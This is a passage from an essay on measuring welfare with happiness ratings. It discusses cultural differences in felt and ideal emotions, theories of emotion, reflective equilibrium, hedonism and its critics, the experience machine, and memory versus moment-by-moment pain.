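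Researchers could ask people which number is neutral, but the wording could change the answer. If they ask which number means "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" with life, people may well choose the middle of the scale. If they ask how low a rating could go before living longer would stop being worthwhile, many people would probably choose a much lower number, since someone can be dissatisfied with her life and still be very glad to have it. She may also want to keep living through years of bad feeling for the sake of her children, so her answer to the second question wouldn't show where good feelings end and bad ones begin.

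A hedonist could avoid questions about whole lives by asking people to mark the moments when they feel neither good nor bad. If neutral feelings are the same for everyone, as Kahneman and colleagues suggest with their example of pails of water, these marks would align the zero points of people's scales. They would not show whether a point is the same size on each scale, since two people can agree on what feels neutral and still differ in how much better than neutral one point represents.

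Hibbard's design assigns people who have died a value of 0, the lowest rating anyone can give. He includes them in the average because the system could otherwise raise it by letting dissatisfied people die. But this puts the neutral point at the bottom of the scale, so even a life of constant agony can't count as worse than death.

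## How culture shapes what people feel and want to feel

Suppose another town, in a country with a different culture, has the same choice between a park and a festival. Its residents rate the park much as Ana, Ben and Chi did, but give the festival an average of 4, compared with 6 in the first town. Culture could have lowered the average in four ways, and a welfare function should treat each one differently.

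| Where culture enters | What might explain the 4 | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Which events cause a feeling | Loud crowds make people there anxious | Keep the rating, but predict feelings in this town separately |
| Which feelings occur | People feel delight and unease together | Keep both feelings and record them separately |
| Which feelings people want | People enjoy the festival but would rather feel calm | If hedonism is true, count only the enjoyment |
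| How people report feelings | People enjoy the festival but think it rude to say so | Convert the rating to a shared scale |

The wrong correction can be worse than none. If the town assumes people are being modest and raises the 4 to a 6, but they are actually anxious, it may pay for a festival they don't enjoy.

Correcting for modesty would also be hard. The numbers a and b convert all of a person's ratings in the same way, but these residents understate only their excitement. The town would need a separate conversion for each kind of feeling.

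### Events that cause feelings

People may learn to take pleasure in different things. People in individualistic cultures tend to see happiness as a personal achievement, while people in Japan see it more as social harmony and mutual sympathy, according to a passage quoted in *A two-dimensional conceptual framework for understanding mental well-being*. If so, a promotion that makes colleagues resentful might please an American employee more than a Japanese one.

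Cultures may also differ in how strongly events affect people. Oishi, Diener and colleagues (2004), in *Cross-Situational Consistency*, found that some people generally feel better than others in non-Western samples too, but that situations influenced people's feelings more in some cultures than in others. In the happiness equation, people everywhere have baselines, but the weights on events may be larger in some places than in others.

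These differences don't require changing the ratings. A promotion that pleased nobody adds nothing to the total, wherever it happened. But the rule that predicts feelings, r = f(x, θ), has to account for the differences, either by giving each culture its own parameters θ or by describing events more fully in x. Perhaps Americans and Japanese dislike colleagues' resentment equally, but promotions cause more of it in Japan. A single set of parameters would then work for both countries, as long as x included the colleagues' reactions.

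Showing people from different cultures the same pictures helps researchers compare their feelings, but differences in ratings may still come from how people report those feelings. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults*, compared responses to a standard set of pictures. *A new type of pictorial database* reports American and Chinese ratings of another set, which included 583 images. Chinese participants tended to rate more pleasant images as more arousing, with a correlation of 0.81. American ratings of arousal were spread fairly evenly between pleasant and unpleasant images. The Chinese ratings were highly reliable, so random error doesn't explain this difference. Chinese participants may have found unpleasant images less stirring, or they may have understood the question about arousal differently.

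### Whether good and bad feelings occur together

Some psychologists think that culture determines whether good and bad feelings are opposites. On this view, which Yik (2007) describes in *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, people from Western traditions tend to experience them as opposites because they think of them that way. A university textbook chapter, *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, says that East Asians experience mixed emotions, Westerners experience either positive or negative ones, and people born in Asia but living in the West fall in between.

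Experience sampling, in which researchers repeatedly ask people during the day how they feel at that moment, gives a different result. Scollon, Diener and colleagues (2005) used this method in several cultures for *An Experience Sampling and Cross-Cultural Investigation*. In every culture, when a person's pleasant feelings were stronger than usual, their unpleasant feelings were usually weaker. The correlation was strongly negative, and the researchers concluded that people rarely feel both at once.

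The two findings are compatible because the pattern across people can differ from the pattern within each person. Suppose Ana rates her good and bad feelings 8 and 4 in the morning, then 4 and 8 in the evening. Ben rates his 4 and 0, then 0 and 4. For each of them, good feelings fall by as much as bad ones rise. But Ana's averages are 6 and 6 while Ben's are 2 and 2, so the person who reports more good feeling also reports more bad feeling. A survey about how they feel in general might suggest that Ana often has mixed feelings, when she may only have stronger feelings of both kinds at different times. She may also just give higher numbers to everything.

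Good and bad feelings are opposed at most moments, but people can still sometimes feel both at once, as with the bittersweet film. *Two Sides of Emotion* points out that researchers can't detect these mixed feelings with a single scale from negative to positive. If mixed feelings are more common in one culture, such a scale will lose more information there, and no choice of a and b can restore it.

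People may also have more mixed feelings because they want them. Sims, Tsai and colleagues (2015) conclude that across cultures, how people want to feel shapes how they actually feel, particularly when feelings are mixed. A Hong Kong student told them, "I want to have both balanced sadness and happiness." A culture's ideals can therefore change the total of good and bad feeling, even for a hedonist, who counts only feelings.

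### Calm and excitement

Ideal affect means the feelings a person wants to have or a culture values, as distinct from the feelings people actually have. Tsai, Knutson and Fung (2006), in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, proposed that culture influences ideal affect more than actual affect. They reasoned that American culture encourages people to change their surroundings, which is easier when they are excited, while East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, which is easier when they are calm. As they predicted, European Americans valued excitement more and calm less than Hong Kong Chinese did. In an article for members of the Association for Psychological Science, Tsai added that personality traits such as extraversion account for more of the variation in actual affect than in ideal affect.

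Almost two decades later, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the original responses of 31,034 people from 124 datasets. Participants had rated how much they felt various states in a typical week and how much they ideally wanted to feel them, mostly on a five-point scale. The cultural comparisons used data from 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians.

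The table gives averages of scores that the researchers adjusted so that 0 is each person's own average across all the emotions in the questionnaire. The effect size is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread among individuals.

| | European Americans | East Asians | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want excitement | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Want calm | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Feel excitement | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
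| Feel calm | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

On average, European Americans wanted excitement more than East Asians did, in both published and unpublished data and whichever team collected it. The difference was modest. If people's wants follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian about 59 percent of the time. The difference in how much excitement the two groups felt was small enough to be due to chance.

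The difference in wanting calm has reversed, and European Americans now report wanting it slightly more. Tsai and colleagues suggest that European Americans' wishes changed during two decades that included financial crises and growing political division. Their ratings of ideal calm rose, but by only about 0.01 points a year on the five-point scale. The reversal appeared only in data from other research teams. Tsai's own team found no difference between the groups, so differences in how researchers chose participants may partly explain the reversal.

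Both groups wanted calm more than excitement, so describing one culture as prizing calm and the other as prizing excitement is misleading, at least for what people say about a typical week. East Asian groups also differed from one another. South Koreans wanted excitement more than Japanese and Chinese participants did. The largest difference in ideal affect between two East Asian groups had an effect size of 0.85, more than twice the difference between East Asians and European Americans in wanting excitement.

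The two groups differed more on unpleasant states. Both wanted to avoid feeling dull, sleepy or sluggish, but East Asians were less averse to it (effect size 0.51). East Asians still wanted to feel good much more than they wanted to feel bad, though by a smaller margin than European Americans.

### How much happiness people consider ideal

A culture can also have an ideal of how good a person should feel overall. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, analysed answers from 19,986 people in 66 countries. "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Participants read statements about being satisfied with life and said how much an ideal or perfect person would agree with each one.

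In the researchers' own data, from 49 countries, 97 percent of people thought the ideal was to be at least a little happy, but only about 15 percent chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but said they didn't want to be happier. In Germany, 86 percent thought an ideal person would be at least "very happy". In Bhutan, 81.5 percent chose a lower level, as did at least 70 percent in Japan, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan.

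The average ideal was 7.45 out of 9 in northwestern European countries and 6.51 elsewhere. Krys and colleagues report an effect size of 1.93 for this difference, but it isn't comparable with the 0.32 for excitement because they calculated it from country averages, which vary much less than individuals do. Ideals were higher in countries with more schooling, wealth and individualism, even after the researchers allowed for how satisfied people actually were. They argue that a habit of choosing extreme answers can't explain the pattern, because that habit is more common in less developed countries and would have raised the scores there.

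These results concern judgments about life, which can differ a lot from feelings. The World Database of Happiness, a collection of research findings, lists correlations between life satisfaction and the balance of people's good and bad feelings, such as 0.07 in Nepal, 0.29 in China, and 0.45 in Germany and South Korea. Someone in Nepal who thinks a perfect person would be only moderately satisfied may not want that person to feel any less joy. An answer below the maximum may also express admiration for modesty, because the question is about a perfect person.

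Even if people do think that moderate happiness is best, they could think so for several reasons. Krys and colleagues describe beliefs that happiness brings misfortune, makes people worse or harms others. A hedonist can accept such reasons, because later misfortune and harm to others already lower the total balance of good over bad feeling. Someone disagrees with the hedonist only if they think that, beyond some point, feeling better does a person no good even when it has no bad effects.

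A welfare function could respect that view by ignoring happiness above the level a person's culture considers ideal. But then a rise in happiness from 7 to 8 might count for a German and not for someone in Bhutan, even if both felt the same improvement.

### Answers that differ when feelings do not

Some groups tend to choose the middle of a rating scale, and others the ends. Tsai and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each person's average answer from each of their answers, then dividing by the standard deviation of that person's answers. This method lets researchers compare which feelings people want most, but it removes information that a welfare function needs.

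Suppose Ana rates her good feelings 5 and her bad feelings 1, while Chi rates hers 4 and 2. Both average 3, but Ana's answers are twice as spread out, so the conversion gives them both +1 for good feelings and −1 for bad ones. This is the right correction if Ana only uses the scale more freely, but it erases a real difference if her feelings are stronger. Like the zero-one rule, the conversion gives everyone a similar range, whatever they feel. The small cultural differences in felt excitement and calm therefore don't show that the groups feel equally good overall.

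Tsai and colleagues also tested whether people from different groups with the same underlying level of a feeling would give the same answers. Only 5 of their 16 measures met the usual standard for comparing group averages. The converted and unconverted answers showed similar patterns, which makes the direction of the main results more believable, but not their exact size.

Culture could also affect how people remember their feelings. In *Emotions Across Cultures and Methods*, Scollon, Diener and colleagues studied 46 European American, 33 Asian American, 91 Japanese, 160 Indian and 80 Hispanic students. The students described their feelings in general, reported them during a week of experience sampling, and later recalled that week. Cultural differences appeared on nearly all the measures, so faulty memory can't explain all the differences.

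A questionnaire translated from English may also leave out emotions that matter elsewhere. *Emotions Across Cultures and Methods* reports that adding local emotions in India and Japan made little difference to the conclusions. But pride varied across cultures differently from the other positive emotions, so researchers can't assume that every positive emotion is as pleasant in one culture as in another.

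### Basic emotions and constructed emotions

How much a welfare function can assume about people in other cultures depends partly on what emotions are. According to basic emotion theories, which the psychologist Paul Ekman did much to develop, evolution gave everyone a small set of emotions such as anger and fear. In the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain instead makes emotions by using learned concepts to interpret what is happening in the body. Both views allow for cultural differences, but Barrett's implies that people with different concepts may have different emotions.

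An intermediate view is that everyone has good and bad feelings, but people learn what triggers those feelings and what they mean. Russell's account of core affect fits this view, and Barrett's theory includes the same claim about valence.

Early evidence for basic emotions came from studies of facial expressions. In one experiment, people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea matched posed expressions to emotional situations about as often as North Americans did. Critics object that such experiments give people a short list of answers to choose from. *Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space* explains that participants may have to name an emotion when they noticed only an action or a physical state.

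In 2014, Maria Gendron, Barrett and colleagues tried a freer method with the Himba, a people in northwestern Namibia. They asked Himba and American participants to sort photographs of posed faces into piles by what the people in them were feeling. The American piles roughly followed the expected categories, but the Himba piles did not. When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups came closer to the expected pattern, though large differences remained. In a related experiment with recorded voices, Himba listeners could tell good feelings from bad ones more reliably than they could identify particular emotions. Disa Sauter and colleagues, who had earlier found that Himba listeners recognised basic emotions in voices, disputed this result.

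These experiments test how people interpret faces and voices. Someone could feel fear exactly as an American does and still not group frightened faces together.

Jackson, Watts and colleagues, in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, looked for evidence in vocabulary. They searched a database of 2,474 languages for words that cover two emotions. For example, a Persian word means both grief and regret, and a word in a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, means both grief and anxiety. If a language uses one word for two emotions, its speakers may think of them as similar. The researchers used these shared words to group 24 emotion concepts in each of 20 language families. They then measured how closely the families' groupings matched, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

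Agreement between language families averaged 0.09 for emotions, compared with 0.35 for colours. Nearby families tended to agree more, which suggests that people partly inherit or borrow their emotion concepts.

Valence was nevertheless the best predictor of which emotions were grouped together in 13 of the 19 language families that Jackson and colleagues could test, and arousal was in the other six. Good and bad emotions rarely shared a word, though some Austronesian languages use a single word for pity and love.

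Other studies of vocabulary have similar findings about valence. In *Properties of Central and Peripheral Concepts of Emotion in Japanese and Korean*, Park, Kikutani and colleagues (2022) had people sort 30 emotion words by similarity, and valence was the most important dimension in both languages. Social engagement mattered more than arousal to the Japanese participants, while the Korean participants were sensitive to arousal. In *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023) found that "good", "want", "bad" and "love" had the most connections to other emotion words across languages.

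This evidence favours asking people directly how good they feel over scoring the emotions they name. If a researcher translates a word that covers both pity and love as "pity" and scores it as unpleasant, she may subtract a good feeling from the total. But the vocabulary studies show only that speakers of many languages distinguish good feelings from bad ones, not that a feeling described as mildly good in one language is as good as a feeling described that way in another.

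The theories still differ on how culture affects valence itself. Before a speech, someone with a racing heart may feel excitement or dread, depending on how she has learned to interpret it. If that interpretation changes how good the moment feels, as the theory of constructed emotion suggests, then culture has helped produce her feeling, and a researcher could not remove its influence from her rating to measure a purer feeling underneath.

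### How migrants' feelings change

Researchers can also study learning in migrants, who enter a new culture but keep their bodies and early memories. In 2011, Jozefien De Leersnyder, Batja Mesquita and Heejung Kim studied Korean immigrants in the United States and Turkish immigrants in Belgium. The immigrants and members of the majority recalled emotional situations and rated how strongly they had felt various emotions. The researchers then correlated each immigrant's pattern of ratings with the majority's average pattern.

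Immigrants with more exposure to the new culture and more involvement in it had emotional patterns closer to the majority's. Their attitudes to adopting the culture didn't predict how close they were. This suggests that people learn new emotional habits by taking part in everyday life, whether or not they mean to. But the researchers didn't follow the same people over time, so immigrants whose feelings already resembled the majority's may have found it easier to take part.

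Ideal affect seems to change too, though less predictably. In the meta-analysis, East Asian Americans wanted excitement less than European Americans did and more than East Asians did. Other results for this group depended on which team ran the study and whether the participants were students. Tsai and colleagues think this reflects how much East Asian Americans vary in their ties to the two cultures.

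A person's parameters in a welfare function can therefore go out of date. If Ana moves abroad, the town can't assume that festivals will affect her in ten years as they do now. But the correlations don't show whether she will feel better. Ratings of 2, 4 and 6 for pride, anger and shame correlate perfectly with group averages of 1, 2 and 3, even though each rating is twice as high.

### Whether it matters that a feeling is wanted

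Suppose Mei, who lives in the second town, would get 6 points of enjoyment from an afternoon in the park and 6 from an afternoon at the festival. She was raised to value calm, and she would rather have a calm life than an exciting one. A hedonist has to decide whether the two afternoons are equally good for her.

We can write the value of a moment as

v + km

where v is how good the moment feels, m is how closely it matches the feelings the person wants to have, and k is how much the match counts. If m is 1 in the park and 0 at the festival, the park is worth 6 + k and the festival 6. A hedonist sets k to zero, because on hedonism only the pleasure makes Mei's life better, so the afternoons are equally good.

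One argument for a positive k is that people don't value feelings only for how good they are. *Perception and Evaluation of 23 Positive Emotions in Hong Kong* compared students in Hong Kong and the Netherlands. In both places, the more positive an emotion seemed to students, the more they thought their society valued and approved of it. This link was stronger among the Dutch students, so counting only v would come closer to Dutch ideals than to those of Hong Kong.

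The hedonist can reply that when a match matters, it usually affects v. If Mei feels uneasy about being so excited, the festival feels like a 5, and adding km would count her unease twice. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?* cites evidence that people whose actual feelings are further from their ideal ones have more severe depression, but a hedonist already counts the misery of depression. If both afternoons feel like a 6, including any guilt or regret afterwards, the hedonist will say that Mei's ideal is an opinion about feelings and that the festival did her no less good.

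Counting the match also means that a town could raise the total by persuading people to want whatever they already feel, which would increase m without making anyone feel better. A related problem arises with European Americans, who reported feeling less calm and less excited over the two decades of the meta-analysis while wanting more calm. A hedonist counts the loss of good feeling once, but with a positive k, the group's welfare falls further as the gap between what they feel and what they want grows. That may be the right result if they have lost something they had come to care about.

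Under Heathwood's theory of pleasure, an experience is a pleasure only if the person wants to be feeling it at the time, whereas Tsai's questionnaire asks about a typical week. The theory therefore doesn't offer a compromise, because Mei can want the excitement while it lasts and still think a calm life is better.

Setting k to zero has a drawback. Suppose ten thousand residents all prize calm and would choose the park over the festival after trying both, even though the festival would feel like 6.1 to them and the park like 6. If nothing else differs, the hedonist has to say that the festival is better for every one of them. Hedonism is neutral between calm and excitement but not between cultures, because its claim that more good feeling is always better for a person is closer to German ideals than to Bhutanese ones. The claim may still be true everywhere, but the hedonist can't defend it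 by saying that it merely adds up what people everywhere already care about.

Someone who won't accept that consequence can make k positive, but then it is hard to justify counting only wishes about feelings. Mei's wish to be calm would count even when being calm feels no better than being excited. She may care just as much about being honest, or about her children living near her. If wanting something is enough to make it good for her, a welfare function has to include those wishes too, and it can no longer rely on feelings alone.

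## Which feelings are treated as fixed data and which as errors

Mei thinks a calm afternoon is better for her than an exciting one that feels just as good. A hedonist says she is mistaken, while someone who thinks her welfare also depends on how well an experience matches her ideals says she may be right. Even if they agree about what Mei feels and believes, they disagree about whether a theory of welfare must fit her judgment or may treat it as an error.

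### Fitting a theory to judgments

The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares building a moral theory to drawing a curve through points on a graph. The points are intuitions about what is right in particular cases, and the curve is a set of principles. Unless the points line up, a simple curve will miss many of them, and only a complicated one will pass close to them all. So whoever draws the curve needs some idea of how large the errors in the points are likely to be.

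They also need a prior, a view of how plausible each set of principles is before they look at the cases. Priors usually favour simple principles. The likelihood is the probability that people would have these intuitions if the theory were true, and the best theory has the highest product of prior and likelihood.

Suppose people judge how good ten different afternoons are for those who spend them, on a scale from 0 to 10. Plain hedonism misses these judgments by amounts whose squares add up to 12. A version that marks down happiness based on false beliefs misses by amounts whose squares add up to 4. Before looking at the judgments, we thought plain hedonism was ten times as plausible. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the complicated version comes out ahead when

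(12 − 4) / 2σ² > ln 10 ≈ 2.3

If σ is 1, the left side is 4 and the complicated version wins. If σ is 2, the left side is 1 and plain hedonism wins, even though it fits the judgments less well. This is why Hanson thinks our principles should be simpler the more error we expect in our intuitions.

Hanson applies this to intuitions about health care. He thinks an intuition is more likely to be wrong if it arose by accident or hides a bias towards oneself or one's group. In his account, people evolved to care for the sick partly to show loyalty to their allies, without knowing it, and health care took on this role because it was a large, infrequent expense. If so, our intuitions about health have both problems, and we should apply principles from other areas of life to medicine instead. He says that expecting more error in our intuitions "might, but need not" lead us to a theory as simple as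 utilitarianism.

In a debate with Hanson, the economist Bryan Caplan (2009) took the opposite approach, arguing that moral reasoning should start from specific cases and then generalise, noting exceptions. One of his examples is that it would be wrong for him to walk over and punch Hanson, though not in a boxing match. Hanson said in a comment on the economics website Econlib (2009) that he wasn't very confident in the general rule, but was even less confident in most intuitions about cases. His framework also gives results close to Caplan's for anyone who expects small errors in those intuitions and has no strong preference for simplicity. Much of their disagreement is therefore about σ, the size of those errors.

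Large errors don't always favour a simple theory. With a hundred judgments like the ten above, the difference between the squared misses would be 80, and the complicated version would be preferable even if σ were 2, because independent errors average out. Errors that everyone shares don't average out, but a simpler theory wouldn't correct them either, because a straight line through points that are all too high will also be too high.

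Hanson's later post *Minimal Morality* treats differences between people and cultures as a sign of noise. This assumes that one curve should fit everyone. Researchers who build a dataset by dropping the items people disagree about make the same assumption. But if a promotion that makes colleagues resentful really is better for an American employee than for a Japanese one, conflicting judgments about it may both be right. Simplicity doesn't favour hedonism in particular, either. Hanson settles on the principle that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else objects, which is about wants rather than pleasure.

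### Provisional fixed points

Most moral philosophers fit principles to judgments by a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls starts with considered judgments, which people make confidently, when they are calm and well informed and have nothing to gain. He then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, he revises whichever seems weaker on reflection. In the wide version, people also consider rival theories, the arguments for them, and findings from psychology and other sciences.

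Firm convictions, such as the belief that religious intolerance is unjust, serve as "provisional fixed points". If a theory contradicts one, that is a strong reason to doubt the theory, but a good enough argument could still overturn the conviction.

Rawls's starting conditions favour some data over others. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, shows how much the requirement of confidence can matter. Suppose two principles, P and Q, give different answers in ten cases. Someone is weakly inclined to accept P's answer in all ten, but in one of them she is also certain that Q's answer is right. If we discard weak judgments, Q wins one to nothing. If we count each weak judgment as a fraction u of a certain one, P wins whenever u is above 0.1. Knight would count the weak judgments, but we can't determine u from the ten judgments alone.

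Many defenders of the method agree that nobody should exclude a class of judgments in advance, since the reasons for excluding it are open to debate. Peter Singer objects that this makes the method almost empty, because it is compatible with any view about which judgments to trust. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely accepts the point but says the method still rules out declaring one class of judgments justified before reflection begins. So two people can follow the method equally carefully, and one can end up a hedonist while the other rejects hedonism because of judgments the first decided were mistaken.

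Scientists can often estimate an instrument's errors by checking it against a better one. We have no better instrument for checking judgments about what is good for people, so we have to find another way to decide which judgments are unreliable. Hanson takes his two signs of error from a survey of six philosophers' writings, and he grants that these standards are open to question.

Another response is to stop fitting theories to verdicts. The verdict that the town should choose the park means that the reasons for the park outweigh the reasons for the festival. It depends on those reasons and adds nothing to them, so it shouldn't be used to support a theory. Someone who felt sure that the park should win could set Chi's b to 0.5 to get that result, but his certainty wouldn't be evidence of how much Chi feels. On this view, a strong verdict is useful only as a hint that we may have overlooked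 a reason.

Defenders of verdicts can reply that people often recognise a good choice before they can explain it, as when an experienced nurse senses that a patient is getting worse. But the nurse soon finds out whether she was right, and nobody gets such feedback about verdicts on welfare. A better reply is that reasons need support too. If it seems obvious that pain counts against an option, a critic can ask why we should trust that conviction but not our convictions about particular cases. Some hedonists answer that we feel the badness of pain, so we don't have to rely on a conviction about it.

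### The felt badness of pain

The philosopher Sharon Rawlette defends this answer in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*. She imagines a scientist listing every quality of conscious experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain that the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette argues that we get our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from these qualities. Something is intrinsically good if it is good in itself, whatever its effects. She concludes that the intrinsic badness of an experience is this felt badness.

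She counts how people feel in a situation as evidence about it, but not how they feel when they imagine it. If the thought of a crowded festival makes Mei shudder, the shudder is a brief unpleasant experience, but it doesn't show that the festival would be bad for her.

Some philosophers deny that pain is bad apart from our attitude to it. Christine Korsgaard points out that pain is less horrible when people stop fighting it, even though the sensations stay the same. Rawlette replies that a painful experience normally includes both a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness, and that the two can be separated. After taking morphine or having certain brain operations, some patients still feel the sensation but no longer find it bad. Rawlette doesn't think this badness is just an urge to avoid something, because people can pull away by reflex without consciously feeling pain.

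She also describes the work of Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who couldn't feel injuries to their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings. Brand then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that still had feeling, and patients switched it off. This is good evidence that pain motivates people in a way that information doesn't, but weaker evidence that pain is bad in itself, since a signal could be impossible to ignore without being bad.

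The main difficulty is hedonism's further claim that only feelings are good or bad in themselves. Nobody can observe that, and Rawlette derives it from her definition. G. E. Moore objected to such definitions because people can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, which they couldn't do if "pleasure" and "good" meant the same thing. Rawlette replies that they may be asking whether a pleasure is good overall, including its effects. In her doctoral dissertation, *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), written under her earlier name, Hewitt, she adds that people easily mistake the good or bad things they associate with pleasure for a property of pleasure itself.

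As a test, Rawlette says it would be incoherent to call pleasant feelings intrinsically bad in every way. That may be right, but it shows at most that pleasure is good, not that nothing else is. Someone who says that knowing the truth is also good in itself doesn't sound confused about the meaning of "good". Rawlette could answer that we would have no idea what intrinsic goodness was if we had never felt good or bad, so this person is stretching the concept beyond its source. But people often learn a concept from some examples and correctly apply it to others, as when a child learns what "two" means from her shoes and then counts two songs.

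### The worst possible misery for everyone

In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), Sam Harris starts from a case that he expects everyone to judge alike. *15 years on* (van der Merwe, 2025) describes the resulting ethics as especially influential among the so-called new atheists. According to a passage quoted in Philosophy Now, Harris regards concern for well-being as "the only intelligible basis for morality and values".

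Harris asks readers to imagine a world where every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. According to Warren's *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, Harris argues that if anything is bad, such a world is, and so is any change that moves everyone closer to it. Harris concludes that morality is about the well-being of conscious creatures.

Almost everyone will accept this starting point, but very different welfare functions are compatible with it. Suppose two people's well-being runs from 0, the worst possible misery, to 10. One option gives them 9 and 2, and another gives them 5 and 5. A rule that adds up well-being ranks the first option higher, by 11 to 10, while a rule based only on the worst-off person ranks the second higher. Both rules rank the world where everyone has 0 last, and under both, lowering everyone's well-being is bad. Harris's principle covers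 only changes that make everyone worse off, so like Pareto's unanimity rule, it can't rank the park and the festival.

Even the bottom of the scale is hard to set. If Chi can feel far worse misery than Ana, then giving both of their worst states a value of 0 wrongly treats those states as equally bad. The zero-one rule makes this mistake and also treats everyone's best states as equally good.

Warren also doubts that making everyone worse off must be morally bad. He imagines a comfortable afterlife populated by history's worst people and a button that gives each of them a small misfortune. A mouse bites Hitler's toe, and Stalin's wifi keeps cutting out. Everyone in that world is worse off, but many people will hesitate to say the world is morally worse, because they think justice matters too.

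Harris thinks that we value justice for its effect on well-being. He asks how we would feel if we had designed a perfectly fair society and then learned that slightly less fair rules would have spared millions of people misery. Warren gives the reverse case, a society in which a small gain in happiness would make existing injustices worse. These examples suggest that people trade justice against well-being, so neither shows that one is only a means to the other.

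Warren's strongest objection applies even if we grant that the miserable world is the worst possible. He describes a mechanic who sprays a car's engine with rust treatment but leaves the broken radio alone. The mechanic argues that a completely rusted car would be the worst possible car, so a car's condition depends only on rust. His conclusion doesn't follow. In the same way, the badness of universal misery doesn't show that only misery is bad.

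In Harris's defence, every science rests on assumptions it can't prove. Medicine, for example, assumes that health is worth promoting. This is a fair answer to someone who rejects all assumptions about value. But philosophers disagree about whether well-being is all that matters, while doctors agree that health matters. Even with that agreement, doctors can't use medical research alone to decide how much pain is worth enduring for an extra year of life.

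### Considered judgments and the experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick uses a considered judgment to argue against hedonism. He imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like while they float in a tank and believe that everything is real. Many readers say they wouldn't plug in for life.

Suppose Ana spends her life among friends who love her, and a second woman has the same experiences in the machine. Their ratings match at every moment, so with the same conversion and weight, their lives add the same amount to W. If we judge that Ana's life went better for her, a hedonist can't accommodate that judgment by changing a number and has to call it an error.

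Rawlette attributes the judgment to the machine's risks. People inside it can't learn about threats to their future or do anything about them, and they have to trust whoever runs the machine. She adds that if the machine were intelligent enough to be perfectly safe, people outside would no longer be needed to help anyone, so life there would look less attractive too. This helps explain why people would refuse a real machine. It is a weaker explanation of how we judge Ana and the woman in the tank, because we can compare their lives after both are over and nothing has gone wrong.

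Another explanation is that people prefer the life they know. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered most to everyone, nearly all of them should have left. Familiarity therefore probably accounts for some of the reluctance to plug in, but it doesn't explain why about half would give up everything they knew for a real life they knew nothing about.

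A more general objection is that considered judgments may come from biases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which the order and wording of cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Singer argues that some judgments are emotional reactions that evolved in circumstances that no longer exist. People using wide reflective equilibrium can discount the judgments that such findings call into question. But evolution can also explain our aversion to pain, so a hedonist needs to explain why evolutionary explanations discredit only the judgments that go against hedonism. Rawlette answers that we feel the badness of pain directly, but this answer is only as strong as her argument for that claim.

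A hedonist doesn't have to talk people out of their judgment about the machine. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, suggests that a moral theory can fit with an intuition by approving of people having it, even if the theory doesn't imply that the intuition is true. Hedonists could approve of the aversion to the machine because people who care about reality are more likely to help each other. This reduces the conflict between hedonism and ordinary attitudes, but doesn't help decide whether Ana's life really was better.

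### When memories disagree with moments

Feelings can also conflict with later judgments about them. In the cold-water experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, most people chose to repeat 90 seconds of pain that eased towards the end rather than 60 seconds that didn't. If the water at 14°C feels like −8 at every moment and the extra 30 seconds average −6, the short trial adds up to −480 point-seconds and the long one to −660. Most people therefore chose the trial with more total pain. The colonoscopy patients' later ratings likewise hardly depended on how long the procedure had lasted.

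In a later trial, published in 2003, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to the usual procedure or to one with a gentler ending, in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three extra minutes. This was uncomfortable but not very painful. The patients who had the gentler ending rated the procedure as less unpleasant afterwards (4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9) and were somewhat more likely to return for another.

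A hedonist can treat the memory as the error, because the later rating is a report about earlier feelings and leaves out how long they lasted. Correcting that report requires no standard beyond the feelings themselves.

But remembering feels good or bad too. If recalling the longer trial is one point less unpleasant than recalling the shorter one, three minutes of recollection would make up for the extra 180 point-seconds of pain. A patient who returns for another colonoscopy may also avoid a painful cancer. So counting these later feelings could justify the gentler ending, which is consistent with hedonism.

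We can't settle how to combine feelings by counting more of them. Someone who knew exactly how both trials felt might still prefer the longer one because she cares about how an ordeal ends. Hedonists reply that a moment counts the same whether it comes first or last, but we can't find out whether that is true by examining the moments themselves.

### Contentment in bad circumstances

People who have lost a great deal sometimes report being fairly happy. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Philip Brickman and colleagues, 29 people paralysed in accidents rated their present happiness at an average of 2.96 out of 5, above the middle of the scale but well below the comparison group's 3.82.

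Studies that follow the same people over time differ on how far life satisfaction recovers after disability. In 2007, Richard Lucas used large German and British surveys and found that life satisfaction fell when people became disabled and recovered little afterwards. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30 percent after a severe one.

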